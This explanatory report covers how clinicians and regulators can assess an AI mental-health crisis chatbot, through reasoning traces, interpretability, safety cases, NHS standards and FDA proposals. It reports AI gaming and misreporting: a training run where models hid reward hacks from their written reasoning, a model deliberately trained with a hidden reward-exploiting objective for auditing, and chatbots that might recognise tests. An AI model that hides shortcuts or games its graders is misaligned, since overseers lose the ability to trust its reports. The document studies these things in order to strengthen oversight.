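This table lists greater trust as a benefit, but greater trust is harmful if the model is wrong. In one of the six safety studies, researchers chose cases the AI got wrong, and clinicians still went along with it in 86% of them. In another, more detailed explanations made diagnoses less accurate. Both studies that found a safety benefit had designed their explanations to make clinicians stop and think, for instance by presenting contrasting arguments. The evidence is also limited. Of the 51 studies, about two-thirds involved ten clinicians or fewer, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60%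 as having a high risk of bias.

Some results are more favorable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. But the review also lists that study among three in which clinicians sometimes relied on the AI too much or favored advice that confirmed their own view.

Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers. An approver should therefore record her own view of a case before she looks at the model's answer or its explanation.

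### The model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. For the man with the dog, the chatbot might write that giving away a pet can be a warning sign and that it should ask him directly. A psychiatrist can read this without help and will find it far more natural than a heatmap.

She can use the text in two ways. The first is to check it as an argument about the person, and there is fairly good evidence that this helps. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. Some worked alone, and others saw GPT-4's output, which was either a diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked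 alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

Part of that 7.2-point advantage may come from better advice, because GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it didn't. The advantage also was not statistically significant after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' backgrounds. Still, it makes sense that reasoning about the patient is useful, because a radiologist can compare each step with the scan, and a false step is a warning even if the model reached its diagnosis in some other way.

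The second use of the text is as evidence of why the model acted. This use matters more for approval, but the text is much less dependable for it. A model may not write down everything that affected its answer, and training can make the omissions worse.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a clear case. Google analyzed a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here is reward hacking, meaning that the model gets a good score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

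- Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common.
- The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving, but its conduct was getting worse. In a comparable run where the scoring process could not see the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run with the penalty as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

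These figures also give an error rate for the method. A person who looked only for admitted shortcuts would have missed about one in nine shortcuts before the penalty had any effect, and more than one in three by the end. The rates come from one small run, so they don't apply to a crisis chatbot, but an approver can ask the chatbot's developer for the equivalent figure.

She should also ask whether any part of the training rewarded or penalized the reasoning. If a company wanted its chatbot to sound caring and penalized it for writing "this user is probably just seeking attention" in its reasoning, the chatbot might stop writing such remarks and still give those users careless replies. Cheng also notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a test of how well models control what they write in their reasoning. The better a model is at this, the less an approver can conclude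 from reasoning that contains nothing alarming.

A clinician can test the written reasons herself by changing the case. If the chatbot writes that it asked about suicide because of the dog, she can remove the dog and rerun the conversation several times. If the chatbot still asks just as often, the dog was not the main reason. She can also add something that should not matter, such as the user's age or a spelling mistake. If this changes the replies but the written reasons never mention it, they have left out a real cause.

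### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for causes in the model's internal calculations. As the model reads a message, its units produce a long list of numbers, called its activity. A single unit usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity across many units.

A common way to find features is to train a second, simpler network to rebuild the activity from a large dictionary of patterns while using only a few at a time. If *x* is the activity, the second network finds an approximation of the form

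*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

where each *d* is a pattern from the dictionary and each *a* is its strength, which is zero for nearly all of them. The approximation leaves out some of the activity.

The patterns have no names at first, so a person or a language model names each one by reading the passages in which it is strongest and guessing what they share. In 2024 Anthropic found one such pattern, called a feature, in one of its Claude models. The feature was strong when a text mentioned or an image showed the Golden Gate Bridge.

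A feature's name is only a hypothesis until researchers test it by raising or lowering the feature's strength while the model is running. When Anthropic strongly raised the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. This is much better evidence than a match between the name and the passages that activate the feature, because it shows that the feature affects what the model writes.

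A psychiatrist who can't find or change a model's features may still be the best person to name them. Engineers might label a feature "suicidal intent" after reading 50 messages in which it was strong. She might notice that all 50 writers sounded hopeless and none sounded calm. "Hopelessness" would be a better name, and the difference matters because some people become calm once they have decided to die.

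DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing the Inference Processes of Medical-Image Classifiers*, studied five classifiers designed to distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes. They used generative AI to alter each picture until a classifier's output changed, then asked dermatologists what differed between the versions. The classifiers relied partly on signs that dermatologists use, such as pigment patterns in the lesion, but also on features that should not matter, including the color balance of the photograph and the texture of the surrounding skin.

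This method changes the picture rather than the inside of the model, so outsiders can use it more easily. It also divides the work well, since software finds a change that affects the model's output and physicians interpret it. A team could similarly make small edits to crisis messages until the chatbot stops offering the helpline, then have a psychiatrist compare the original and edited versions. It would be reassuring if the edits mostly removed signs of danger, but if they mostly turned standard English into slang, the chatbot would be failing people because of how they write.

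### Audits for a hidden objective

A model can behave well for a reason its developers never intended. For example, if an LLM judge gives high scores to any reply that contains a phone number, a chatbot might learn to give out a helpline number because doing so raises its score. It would pass the judge's tests but might still fail to help a user whose danger the judge tends to miss.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic created a model with this kind of problem to see whether auditors could discover it. They first trained it on documents describing errors in the automated scoring systems that developers use in training, such as a supposed preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned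 the general aim of getting high scores from these systems.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three discovered the objective. The team that failed could only chat with the model, while the others could also examine its internals and training data. This supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much examining the internals helped, because the successful teams also searched the training data. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate reliably.

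*AuditBench* (2026) includes 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior that direct questions don't reveal. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that worked only through conversation with the model. Some tools that worked well in isolation did not help the agent reach the right conclusion. How the researchers implanted a behavior also greatly affected how easily the agent found it, so a success rate on planted problems may not hold for problems that arise by accident.

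For now, an interpretability audit is useful alongside testing but is a poor substitute for it. An approver should ask what the audit found that conversations with the chatbot had not. If it found nothing new, it adds little to the test results.

### What makes a finding usable

An engineer might report that "feature 48,213 mediates the safety response". A psychiatrist can't do anything with that. A finding becomes useful to her when it has four parts, illustrated here with invented figures:

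- *A claim in her own terms.* The chatbot offers the helpline mainly when the user sounds hopeless.
- *An intervention that shows cause.* With the hopelessness feature turned down, the chatbot offers the helpline in 31 of 100 veiled crisis messages instead of 94. With an unrelated feature turned down by the same amount, it still does so in 93, so the drop isn't just the result of disturbing the model.
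- *A prediction she can check.* The chatbot should often miss people who describe a plan calmly.
- *An error rate for the method.* The same procedure has been right about 40 of 50 models in which the researchers already knew the cause, and it has raised few false alarms on models with nothing wrong.

The prediction is the most valuable part, because she can test it without trusting the engineers. She writes 50 messages from people who have made a plan and feel at peace with it, and 50 in which the same plan comes with despair, then checks whether the chatbot's replies support the finding. This is like the check in which an expert predicts replies to new cases, except that the prediction comes from the interpretability finding. If the prediction is right, she has found a dangerous gap that a suite of only despairing messages would have missed, and the company can fix it or exclude those users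 from the approval.

The domain expert has to take the intervention largely on trust, but she can ask an independent team to repeat it. She can also ask how many features the researchers examined before choosing this one, because someone who searches through thousands will find a few that seem to fit almost any explanation.

### Finding a bad reason and ruling one out

Good evidence that the chatbot acts for one bad reason can be enough to refuse approval. If it stops offering the helpline whenever a message contains slang, the approver doesn't need to know anything else about its internals to refuse. To show that no bad reason exists, researchers would have to account for everything that could affect the reply. But their dictionary of features leaves out part of the model's activity, some features have the wrong names, and a bad reason may affect replies only in conversations they never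 examined.

Finding that a model uses relevant features doesn't rule out that it also uses irrelevant ones. The melanoma classifiers used both the pigment patterns that dermatologists look for and the color balance of the photograph. An audit that stopped after finding the pigment patterns would have been accurate but badly misleading.

How much a clean audit should reassure the approver depends on how often the method catches problems that are there. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the chatbot has a serious hidden flaw. If the method finds 80% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to

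0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.048

or about 5%. If the method finds only 30% of them, the chance falls to about 15%, which is hardly better than before the audit. Physicians reason this way about negative scans, and they would not accept one from a scanner whose sensitivity nobody had measured.

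## Safety cases signed by clinicians

An approver who has a specification, test results and an interpretability audit still has to decide whether they justify using the chatbot. A safety case puts that reasoning in writing, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other dangerous industries later adopted them.

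A safety case is usually an argument about risk, so the people who write it have to show that they found the relevant dangers and dealt with each one. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol, contrasts this with approaches that assume a technology is safe if its makers followed specific technical standards. An argument about risk suits learned behavior better, because a company can follow every engineering standard and still not know how often its chatbot recognizes despair in a user.

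### Two standards and a named clinician

England's National Health Service (NHS) already asks clinicians to sign safety cases for software. Standard DCB0129 covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers the hospitals and other organizations that use their products. Both require a clinical safety officer, a clinical safety case, and a hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm a patient and what the organization has done about each. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* specifies that the officer must be a senior clinician who is registered with a professional body, such as the General Medical Council, and trained in clinical risk management.

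A manufacturer can reuse one safety case for all its customers, but each organization that deploys the product must write its own, because the risk depends on the setting. The crisis chatbot is less dangerous in a clinic where a nurse reads the night's conversations every morning than in one where nobody does.

The NHS introduced the standards in 2009, and the current versions date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they do not adequately address the risks of AI, a gap that all 11 of its focus groups also identified. NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes a public consultation, held from June 29 to September 11, 2026, on whether to extend the guidance to AI, whether to keep the safety officer, and whether experienced people who are not registered professionals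 should be able to do the job. NHS England plans to publish a summary of the responses with its proposals. For now, health bodies only have to "have regard to" the standards, but recent changes in the law would let a revised version bind both them and their IT suppliers.

Many organizations don't follow the current versions. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organizations. Where the replies were complete enough to tell, 17% of the software in use had both safety cases and 70% had neither.

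### From a hazard to a signature

Suppose an NHS mental health trust, which runs services for one area, wants to offer the crisis chatbot to adults waiting for therapy. The safety officer would start by listing the hazards. At RDaSH, a trust in the north of England, she would hold a workshop with clinical and IT staff and record every hazard they identified. A nurse might mention that patients often write at three in the morning, when the crisis team is short-staffed. Someone from IT might add that the supplier changes the model every few weeks.

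The officer then rates each hazard for severity and likelihood. The safety case report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, which concerns shared care records, uses five levels of each and a grid to combine them into a score from 1 to 5. A hazard that could kill one patient is "major", and one that could kill several is "catastrophic". A score of 1 needs no action, and a 2 is tolerable if the cost of reducing the risk further would outweigh the benefit. A 3 is acceptable only when further reduction is impractical, and a 4 or 5 is unacceptable.

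Next she records the controls, which are the measures that make the harm less likely or less severe, and rates the hazard again. Part of the trust's log might look like this:

| Hazard | First rating | Controls | Remaining rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot misses a suicidal crisis | Major, high: 4 | Crisis training, a separate classifier that displays a helpline banner, a nurse who reads flagged conversations | Major, low: 3 |
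| The helpline number doesn't work | Major, medium: 3 | The number is fixed text, and a program checks it daily | Major, very low: 2 |
| The chatbot treats an ordinary complaint as a crisis | Minor, high: 2 | The chatbot asks one direct question first | Minor, medium: 2 |

An engineer can fully confirm the controls in the second row because they are ordinary code. The first row depends mostly on learned behavior, so the officer needs test results to justify changing "high" to "low".

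The likelihood rating also depends on what the officer is counting. Suppose the trust's users have 500 crises a year, the chatbot misses 2% of them, and one miss in 20 leads to a death. The chance of a death is then 1 in 1,000 per crisis. That fits the grid's description of "low" well ("could occur but in the great majority of occasions will not"), and the score is 3. If 100 similar trusts use the chatbot, about 50 people a year will die after it misses a crisis. For the manufacturer, the same failure rate is almost certain to cause several deaths, which scores 5. The officer should write down whether her rating is per crisis, per year at her trust, or per year for everyone who uses the product.

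Finally, she judges the remaining risk and signs. For the 3 in the first row, she has to explain why further reduction is impractical. For example, she might have decided against excluding everyone who has recently attempted suicide because those patients would then have no support at night. At RDaSH, a governance group then approves the safety case, and the chief executive or the director of health informatics authorizes the release and accepts the remaining risk for the organization.

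It is fairer for an executive to accept the risk than for the officer to carry it alone. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) warn in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* that companies that simply add clinicians as the last checkpoint could turn them into "liability sinks", much like operators in a "moral crumple zone". An officer who signs for a model she can't inspect could also become a liability sink.

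### A small safety case for the crisis chatbot

The safety case has to connect the hazards and the evidence to one conclusion, the top claim. The trust's top claim might be "Version 4.1 of the chatbot, with our settings, is acceptably safe until June 30 as support between appointments for adults on our waiting list who write in English." The officer divides this into smaller claims and lists the evidence for each one and the doubts that would defeat it.

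| Subclaim | Evidence | Doubts that would defeat it | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification asks for the right replies to the dangers these patients face | Clauses, decided cases, hazard log | A common danger is missing, such as psychosis after childbirth | Clinician |
| The chatbot gives those replies often enough | Results on new cases written by outsiders | The cases are too alike, or the grader passes warm replies that never ask about danger | Clinician for the cases and grades, technical reviewer for the statistics and the version tested |
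| It behaves the same way with patients | A trial run alongside staff, disguised tests, interpretability findings | It recognizes the tests, or patients write differently | Mostly technical reviewer |
| Something else catches most of its failures | Tests of the classifier on the chatbot's own failures, the nurse's rota | The classifier misses the same messages, or nobody reads flagged conversations on Sundays | Both |
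| The trust will notice if the chatbot gets worse | Supplier's contract, monthly review of conversations | The supplier updates the model without notice | Clinician for the review, technical reviewer for the version records |

A safety case needs to explain why its evidence supports each subclaim. For example, a chatbot passing 996 of 1,000 tests supports the subclaim that it gives the right replies often enough only if the test cases resemble real crises, the grader was accurate and 99.6% is enough. Feakins and colleagues criticize a published outline of an AI safety case for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence was sufficient. A clinician can often spot a missing step like this by asking why the claim follows from the evidence.

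The top claim is also less certain than any of the subclaims it depends on, which is easy to miss after reading five reassuring pages. If the officer is 90% confident in each subclaim, and her doubts about them are unrelated, she should be only about 59% confident that all five are true.

The officer can't judge the whole table, so it makes sense for two people to sign. The technical reviewer, who should not work for the supplier, would confirm in writing that the test results came from version 4.1, that nobody trained the model on the test cases, and that the statistics are right. The officer would sign for the clinical judgments and state that she relied on the reviewer for the rest. The English standards don't yet provide for this, but NHS England asked in its consultation whether the standards should define a role to support the officer and whether officers need access to specialist technical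 expertise.

### York's method for learned components

The University of York has developed a method for building the technical half of such an argument, known as AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Decide what the learned component must do for the whole system to be safe.
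2. Turn this into requirements that engineers can measure.
3. Show that the data are suitable.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify that the model meets the requirements.
6. Test it inside the complete system.

At the end of each stage, the developers use their evidence to fill in a template for that part of the argument. If a later stage goes badly, they return to an earlier one. The full process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians.

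A clinician should pay most attention to the second stage. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must correctly locate pedestrians at a crossing from 50 meters away. For the model, this becomes a requirement that the boxes it draws around people in the camera image be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole person. A road safety expert could approve the first requirement immediately, but would need help to see whether the second means the same thing.

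For the chatbot, the requirement "notices when a patient is in danger" might become "flags at least 95% of the messages that two out of three psychiatrists rated as dangerous". A psychiatrist might see that a model could meet the second requirement perfectly and still miss dangers that are visible only across several messages.

AMLAS does not check whether the safety requirements given to the component are correct. The template for the first stage lists their correctness as an assumption, and Hawkins and colleagues expect the requirements for the whole system to come from domain experts or regulations. If the clinicians get those wrong, the engineers will show that the component meets the wrong requirements.

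The method is mainly for models that learn from a fixed set of examples, especially those that sort things into categories, so it fits the crisis classifier better than the chatbot's replies. Hawkins and colleagues think that systems trained by reinforcement learning may also benefit. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* adds that methods of this kind do not fully cover how clinicians work with the AI. At the trust, the gaps would include whether the nurse still takes flagged conversations seriously after a month of false alarms.

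### Clinicians define what is unsafe

The AI Clinician study shows what clinicians can contribute to such a process. The AI Clinician is a research system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, it was trained by reinforcement learning on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients. Its original reward depended only on whether the patient was alive 90 days later.

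In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied the principles of AMLAS to a decision support system for sepsis treatment. Because there is no agreed best treatment for sepsis, they used clinical experts and earlier research to define four decisions that looked clearly dangerous, rather than trying to define the right dose. They then counted how often the doctors in the records had made those decisions. Blood pressure in these definitions is the average over a heartbeat, in millimeters of mercury.

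| Unsafe decision | Times the situation arose | How often doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55, but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| Blood pressure above 95, but the maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins, but no fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal or high blood pressure and signs of too much fluid already, but the maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37% |

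The AI Clinician made significantly fewer unsafe recommendations than the doctors in every scenario except the third, where the difference could have been due to chance. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, a figure chosen by trial and error. Across 984,269 decision points, the doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions, compared with 20,079 for the original system and 18,929 for the retrained one. The estimated value of the system's recommendations fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining, on a scale where the doctors scored about 0. Some fall was inevitable because the penalties themselves lower the score.

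The retrained system was safer by this measure, but it still made 88% as many unsafe decisions as the doctors. A safety officer who read only that the developers had "retrained the model with safety constraints" might have expected almost no unsafe decisions. Simple measurements define all four decisions, so a hospital could also add an ordinary rule that stops such a recommendation until a doctor confirms it. No such rule can catch a veiled remark about suicide, so the chatbot's safety officer depends more on measurements of what the training achieved.

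Clinicians should also question the definitions. If doctors left more than half of the patients with very low blood pressure almost untreated, either the care was alarming or the definition was too crude. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some patients were probably receiving end-of-life care, and others may have had a medical reason for unusual treatment, such as a brain hemorrhage that called for high blood pressure. The comparison also used old records, including those used for training, and nobody tested whether avoiding the four decisions would save lives. The comparison is useful evidence about four hazards, but Festor and colleagues list others that a finished product would have to address, such as giving extra fluid to patients with heart failure.

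### Explanations in the hazard log

The English standards assume software that always responds the same way to the same input, and they don't specify what an officer should record about how an AI model reaches its answers. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes adding explanations to the existing documents at five points. A summary of which inputs most influence the model would go into the hazard log, and explanations of individual cases would support testing. Clinicians would then check that they understood the explanations, and the safety case would summarize the findings. After release, the organization would monitor whether the explanations changed.

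Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, illustrates the idea with a simulated sepsis warning system, so there is no evidence yet that the approach makes software safer. The first and last points seem the most promising. If an explanation suggests that the chatbot responds less carefully to messages containing slang, the officer can add a hazard and ask for tests, and she loses little if the explanation was wrong. If the explanations change suddenly after an update, that is a good reason to rerun the tests. But the officer should not lower a hazard's rating just because an explanation looks sensible.

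### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the Nimrod's recent safety case had been the best opportunity to find the design flaws behind the fire. But the people who prepared it treated the work largely as paperwork and assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They left many hazards open or unclassified.

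Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She would rather have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

The trust's officer could easily make the same mistake. By the time she starts writing, the trust may have signed a contract and announced a launch date. Oskrochi and colleagues describe safety cases that were barely altered templates, copies from other organizations, or documents that nobody had updated after the software changed. The standards include no way to audit a safety case's quality, and officers typically qualify after 9 to 12 hours of training, much of it online. The manufacturer's officer is employed by the company whose safety case she signs.

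The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has similarly objected that safety cases have bad effects on how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the criticism is fair for safety cases written just before release, but that a traditional safety case starts with the design and continues until the product is retired. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and tests are only one part of the argument for their safety. This reply is stronger for engines than for chatbots. Engineers can explain why a thicker blade is less likely to break, but nobody can trace a training decision to what a chatbot says with similar confidence. The officer should still ask about training decisions, but the answers can't replace test results.

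One remedy is to record the counterarguments, as in the "doubts" column above. Each doubt needs a named person to investigate it and a written result, and the signature page should list any doubts still open. Some AI researchers would also add a "risk case", a separate argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Even so, having one person spend a week writing the best argument for refusal takes little effort and directly addresses Leveson's concern.

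That person should be independent of the author, as RDaSH's policy already requires for anyone who checks a safety argument. The trust could test its reviewers by occasionally planting a fault, as airports do with baggage screeners. If a reviewer misses that the test report is for version 3.9 instead of 4.1, their approval of other safety cases is weak evidence too.

Before the chatbot is released, while nobody has results to defend, the officer should also set conditions for withdrawing the approval. Suppose the safety case accepts that the chatbot will miss 1% of crises, and clinicians review 100 randomly chosen crisis conversations each month. The trust could agree to suspend the chatbot if they find four or more misses. If the true rate is still 1%, this will happen by chance in about 2% of months, or roughly one year in five. If the rate has risen to 5%, there is about a 74% chance of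 a suspension in the first month. The officer and the executive can decide together whether that is quick enough for the patients and how many needless suspensions the service can tolerate. An unannounced change of model should also suspend the approval.

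## Assessing and licensing AI systems like practitioners

A hospital that sets conditions for suspending its chatbot is treating it a little like a junior doctor on probation. Nobody can directly observe a junior doctor's reasoning either. Medical schools examine her, senior colleagues supervise her, hospitals let her do more alone as she proves reliable, and a licensing body can review her work and withdraw her license. Several researchers have proposed approving AI systems in the same way, and in August 2026 the FDA asked the public whether it should do so.

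For the crisis chatbot, the examination would be a set of new cases written by outsiders. During supervised practice, a counselor would approve each reply before the user saw it. The clinic could then let the chatbot reply on its own during office hours, with a counselor on call, and eventually at night. A panel would review its record every year and whenever the model changed.

In late 2025, Bressman and colleagues suggested licensing medical AI tools as advanced practitioners, either instead of or in addition to FDA clearance. According to Medical Dialogues' summary of the proposal, the FDA's framework has mainly dealt with narrow, well-defined tasks. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in the journal that published the proposal, calls the idea a clever thought experiment but says it would be difficult to decide who is responsible for a licensed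 system and to find regulators with enough expertise to license it.

### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper with no legal force. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and sets no expectations for the evidence companies submit. The paper leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out its ideas. A hospital should therefore be suspicious of a supplier who advertises that a chatbot "meets the FDA's generative AI framework". Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the most important guidance came years later.

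The FDA would start by placing each function of a device on a grid with two axes. One axis is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on it:

- The function gives information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack.
- It directs someone to act, for example by strongly advising them to seek emergency care.
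- It acts under a clinician's supervision.
- It acts entirely by itself.

The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, even if the software is equally independent in both cases.

The crisis chatbot would still rank as high-risk even though it only gives information. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that one of the FDA's high-risk examples is advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating. The FDA is also considering a higher rating for functions that patients use directly, because patients are less able to recognize a wrong answer. It would judge a chatbot on realistic whole conversations, because a conversation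 that begins with general information can end with the chatbot telling someone what to do.

Sending too many people for help would also count as a failure. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) gives the FDA's reasons: unnecessary care, wasted resources, anxiety, and a gradual loss of trust.

### The examination

Doctors qualify without having seen every kind of patient, and the FDA reasons that nobody can test a device with open-ended inputs on every case either. It proposes "benchmarking" (large-scale testing away from patients) on ten elements, and a company would use those that fit its device's purpose and risk. The table's middle column follows Innolitics' account, and the examples in the right column are illustrative.

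| Element | What the tests would probe | Example for the crisis chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing and escalating emergencies | Time taken to escalate as a conversation develops, false reassurance, escalating too little or too much | A user mentions a tight chest after ten messages about antacids |
| Staying within scope | Manipulation, hidden instructions, gradual drift, refusing too much | A user pleads for a new antidepressant dose |
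| Uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | False confidence about disputed or outdated information | "I'm so tired" could mean two things, so the chatbot asks |
| Clinical knowledge | Guidelines, drug interactions, special groups of patients | Someone feels well after an overdose that needs hospital treatment |
| Gathering and analyzing information | Follow-up questions, settling on an explanation too early | The chatbot asks what the person took and when |
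| Quantities and measurements | Doses, unit conversions, implausible values | Forty 500 mg tablets make 20 grams |
| Communication | Plain language, empathy, coercive wording, encouraging too much reliance | A frightened person can follow the instructions |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, long conversations | The reply is as good at message 300 as at message 3 |
| Performance in subgroups | Demographics, dialects, accents, literacy | The user writes in slang |
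| Acting through other software | Safe planning, noticing errors, asking a person before an irreversible step | The chatbot notices that its call to the crisis line failed |

A psychiatrist could write good cases for most of these rows, though she would need an engineer for hidden instructions and failed calls. The company would test the finished product, not just the underlying model. A high score for the model would be weak evidence if the clinic's own instructions had changed how it replies.

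The company would also have to set its methods and pass marks in advance. Clinical guidelines or experts would support the rubrics, and the people judging the answers would be independent of both the device company and the model's developer. An LLM judge would have to be equally independent, though it could still miss dangerous replies. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the FDA asks whether qualified outside organizations could keep hidden test sets, run parts of the assessment or supply the expert judges. Their involvement would address the worry about companies writing, taking and grading their own tests.

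### Supervised practice

After the examination comes "clinical confirmation", in conditions close to real use. Innolitics lists five forms, in increasing order of rigor and exposure of patients:

1. *Retrospective evaluation.* The device processes real inputs from the past.
2. *Shadow deployment.* It runs alongside staff, who record its outputs but keep them out of patients' care.
3. *Standardized patients.* Trained actors use it.
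4. *Clinician adjudication.* Clinicians judge its performance on real cases.
5. *A prospective study.* Researchers follow new patients, sometimes in a randomized trial.

The FDA suggests that some devices would not need a prospective study. But the first two forms are weaker tests of a chatbot than of a device that reads images. If a patient writes that she can't go on, the shadowed chatbot might ask whether she is thinking of suicide, but she never sees the question, so her next message answers the human counselor instead. Shadow deployment can show whether the chatbot's next reply is good at each point, but not where its own conversation would have gone. The third form can test this because actors answer the chatbot's questions, although an actor who knows the script may be easier to understand than a patient.

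Whether a system passes also depends on what it is compared with. According to Wilson Sonsini, the FDA is considering three comparisons: a panel of clinicians who represent the standard of care, clinicians as they perform in ordinary practice, and the care people would get without the device. Suppose 100 people send veiled messages at three in the morning. A panel with time to think would recognize 95 of them, a typical clinician on a night shift would recognize 80, and the clinic now uses an answering machine at night. A chatbot that recognizes 85 would fail against the panel, pass against the night clinician and do far better than the answering machine. An expert should decide which comparison is fair before she sees the score. Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how an "average clinician" standard would fit with legal liability when the device harms someone.

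### Who decides what is good enough

The most serious objection to the paper concerns the pass marks, or acceptance criteria. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) accepts that most of the proposed tests are reasonable and have precedents. But she points out that a device's acceptance criteria should come from its design inputs, which are the requirements its makers write down before they build it. She adds that the FDA does not discuss how to write these requirements for a device whose outputs vary, and that this should arguably be settled before risk grids and methods of assessment.

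The makers of an infusion pump can work out how much error in a dose a patient's body tolerates and set the requirement accordingly. A team could try the same for the crisis chatbot by starting from the harm it is willing to accept. Suppose a service has 500 crises a year, one missed crisis in 20 leads to a death, and the service decides to accept at most one such death in 20 years. With a failure rate of *f*, the expected number of deaths a year is

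500 × *f* × 0.05 = 25*f*

One death in 20 years is 0.05 a year, so *f* can be at most 0.002, or one missed crisis in 500. By the rule of three, the company would need about 1,500 independent test conversations without a failure to support that rate. The arithmetic is easy once somebody has chosen the acceptable number of deaths. The FDA has not proposed who should choose it or on what grounds, and those questions can't be settled by improving the test suite.

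The FDA would want more evidence for riskier devices, but Covington finds that the agency does not say how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, health care providers and device companies all responded. The American Medical Association (AMA) has separately called for risk-based oversight.

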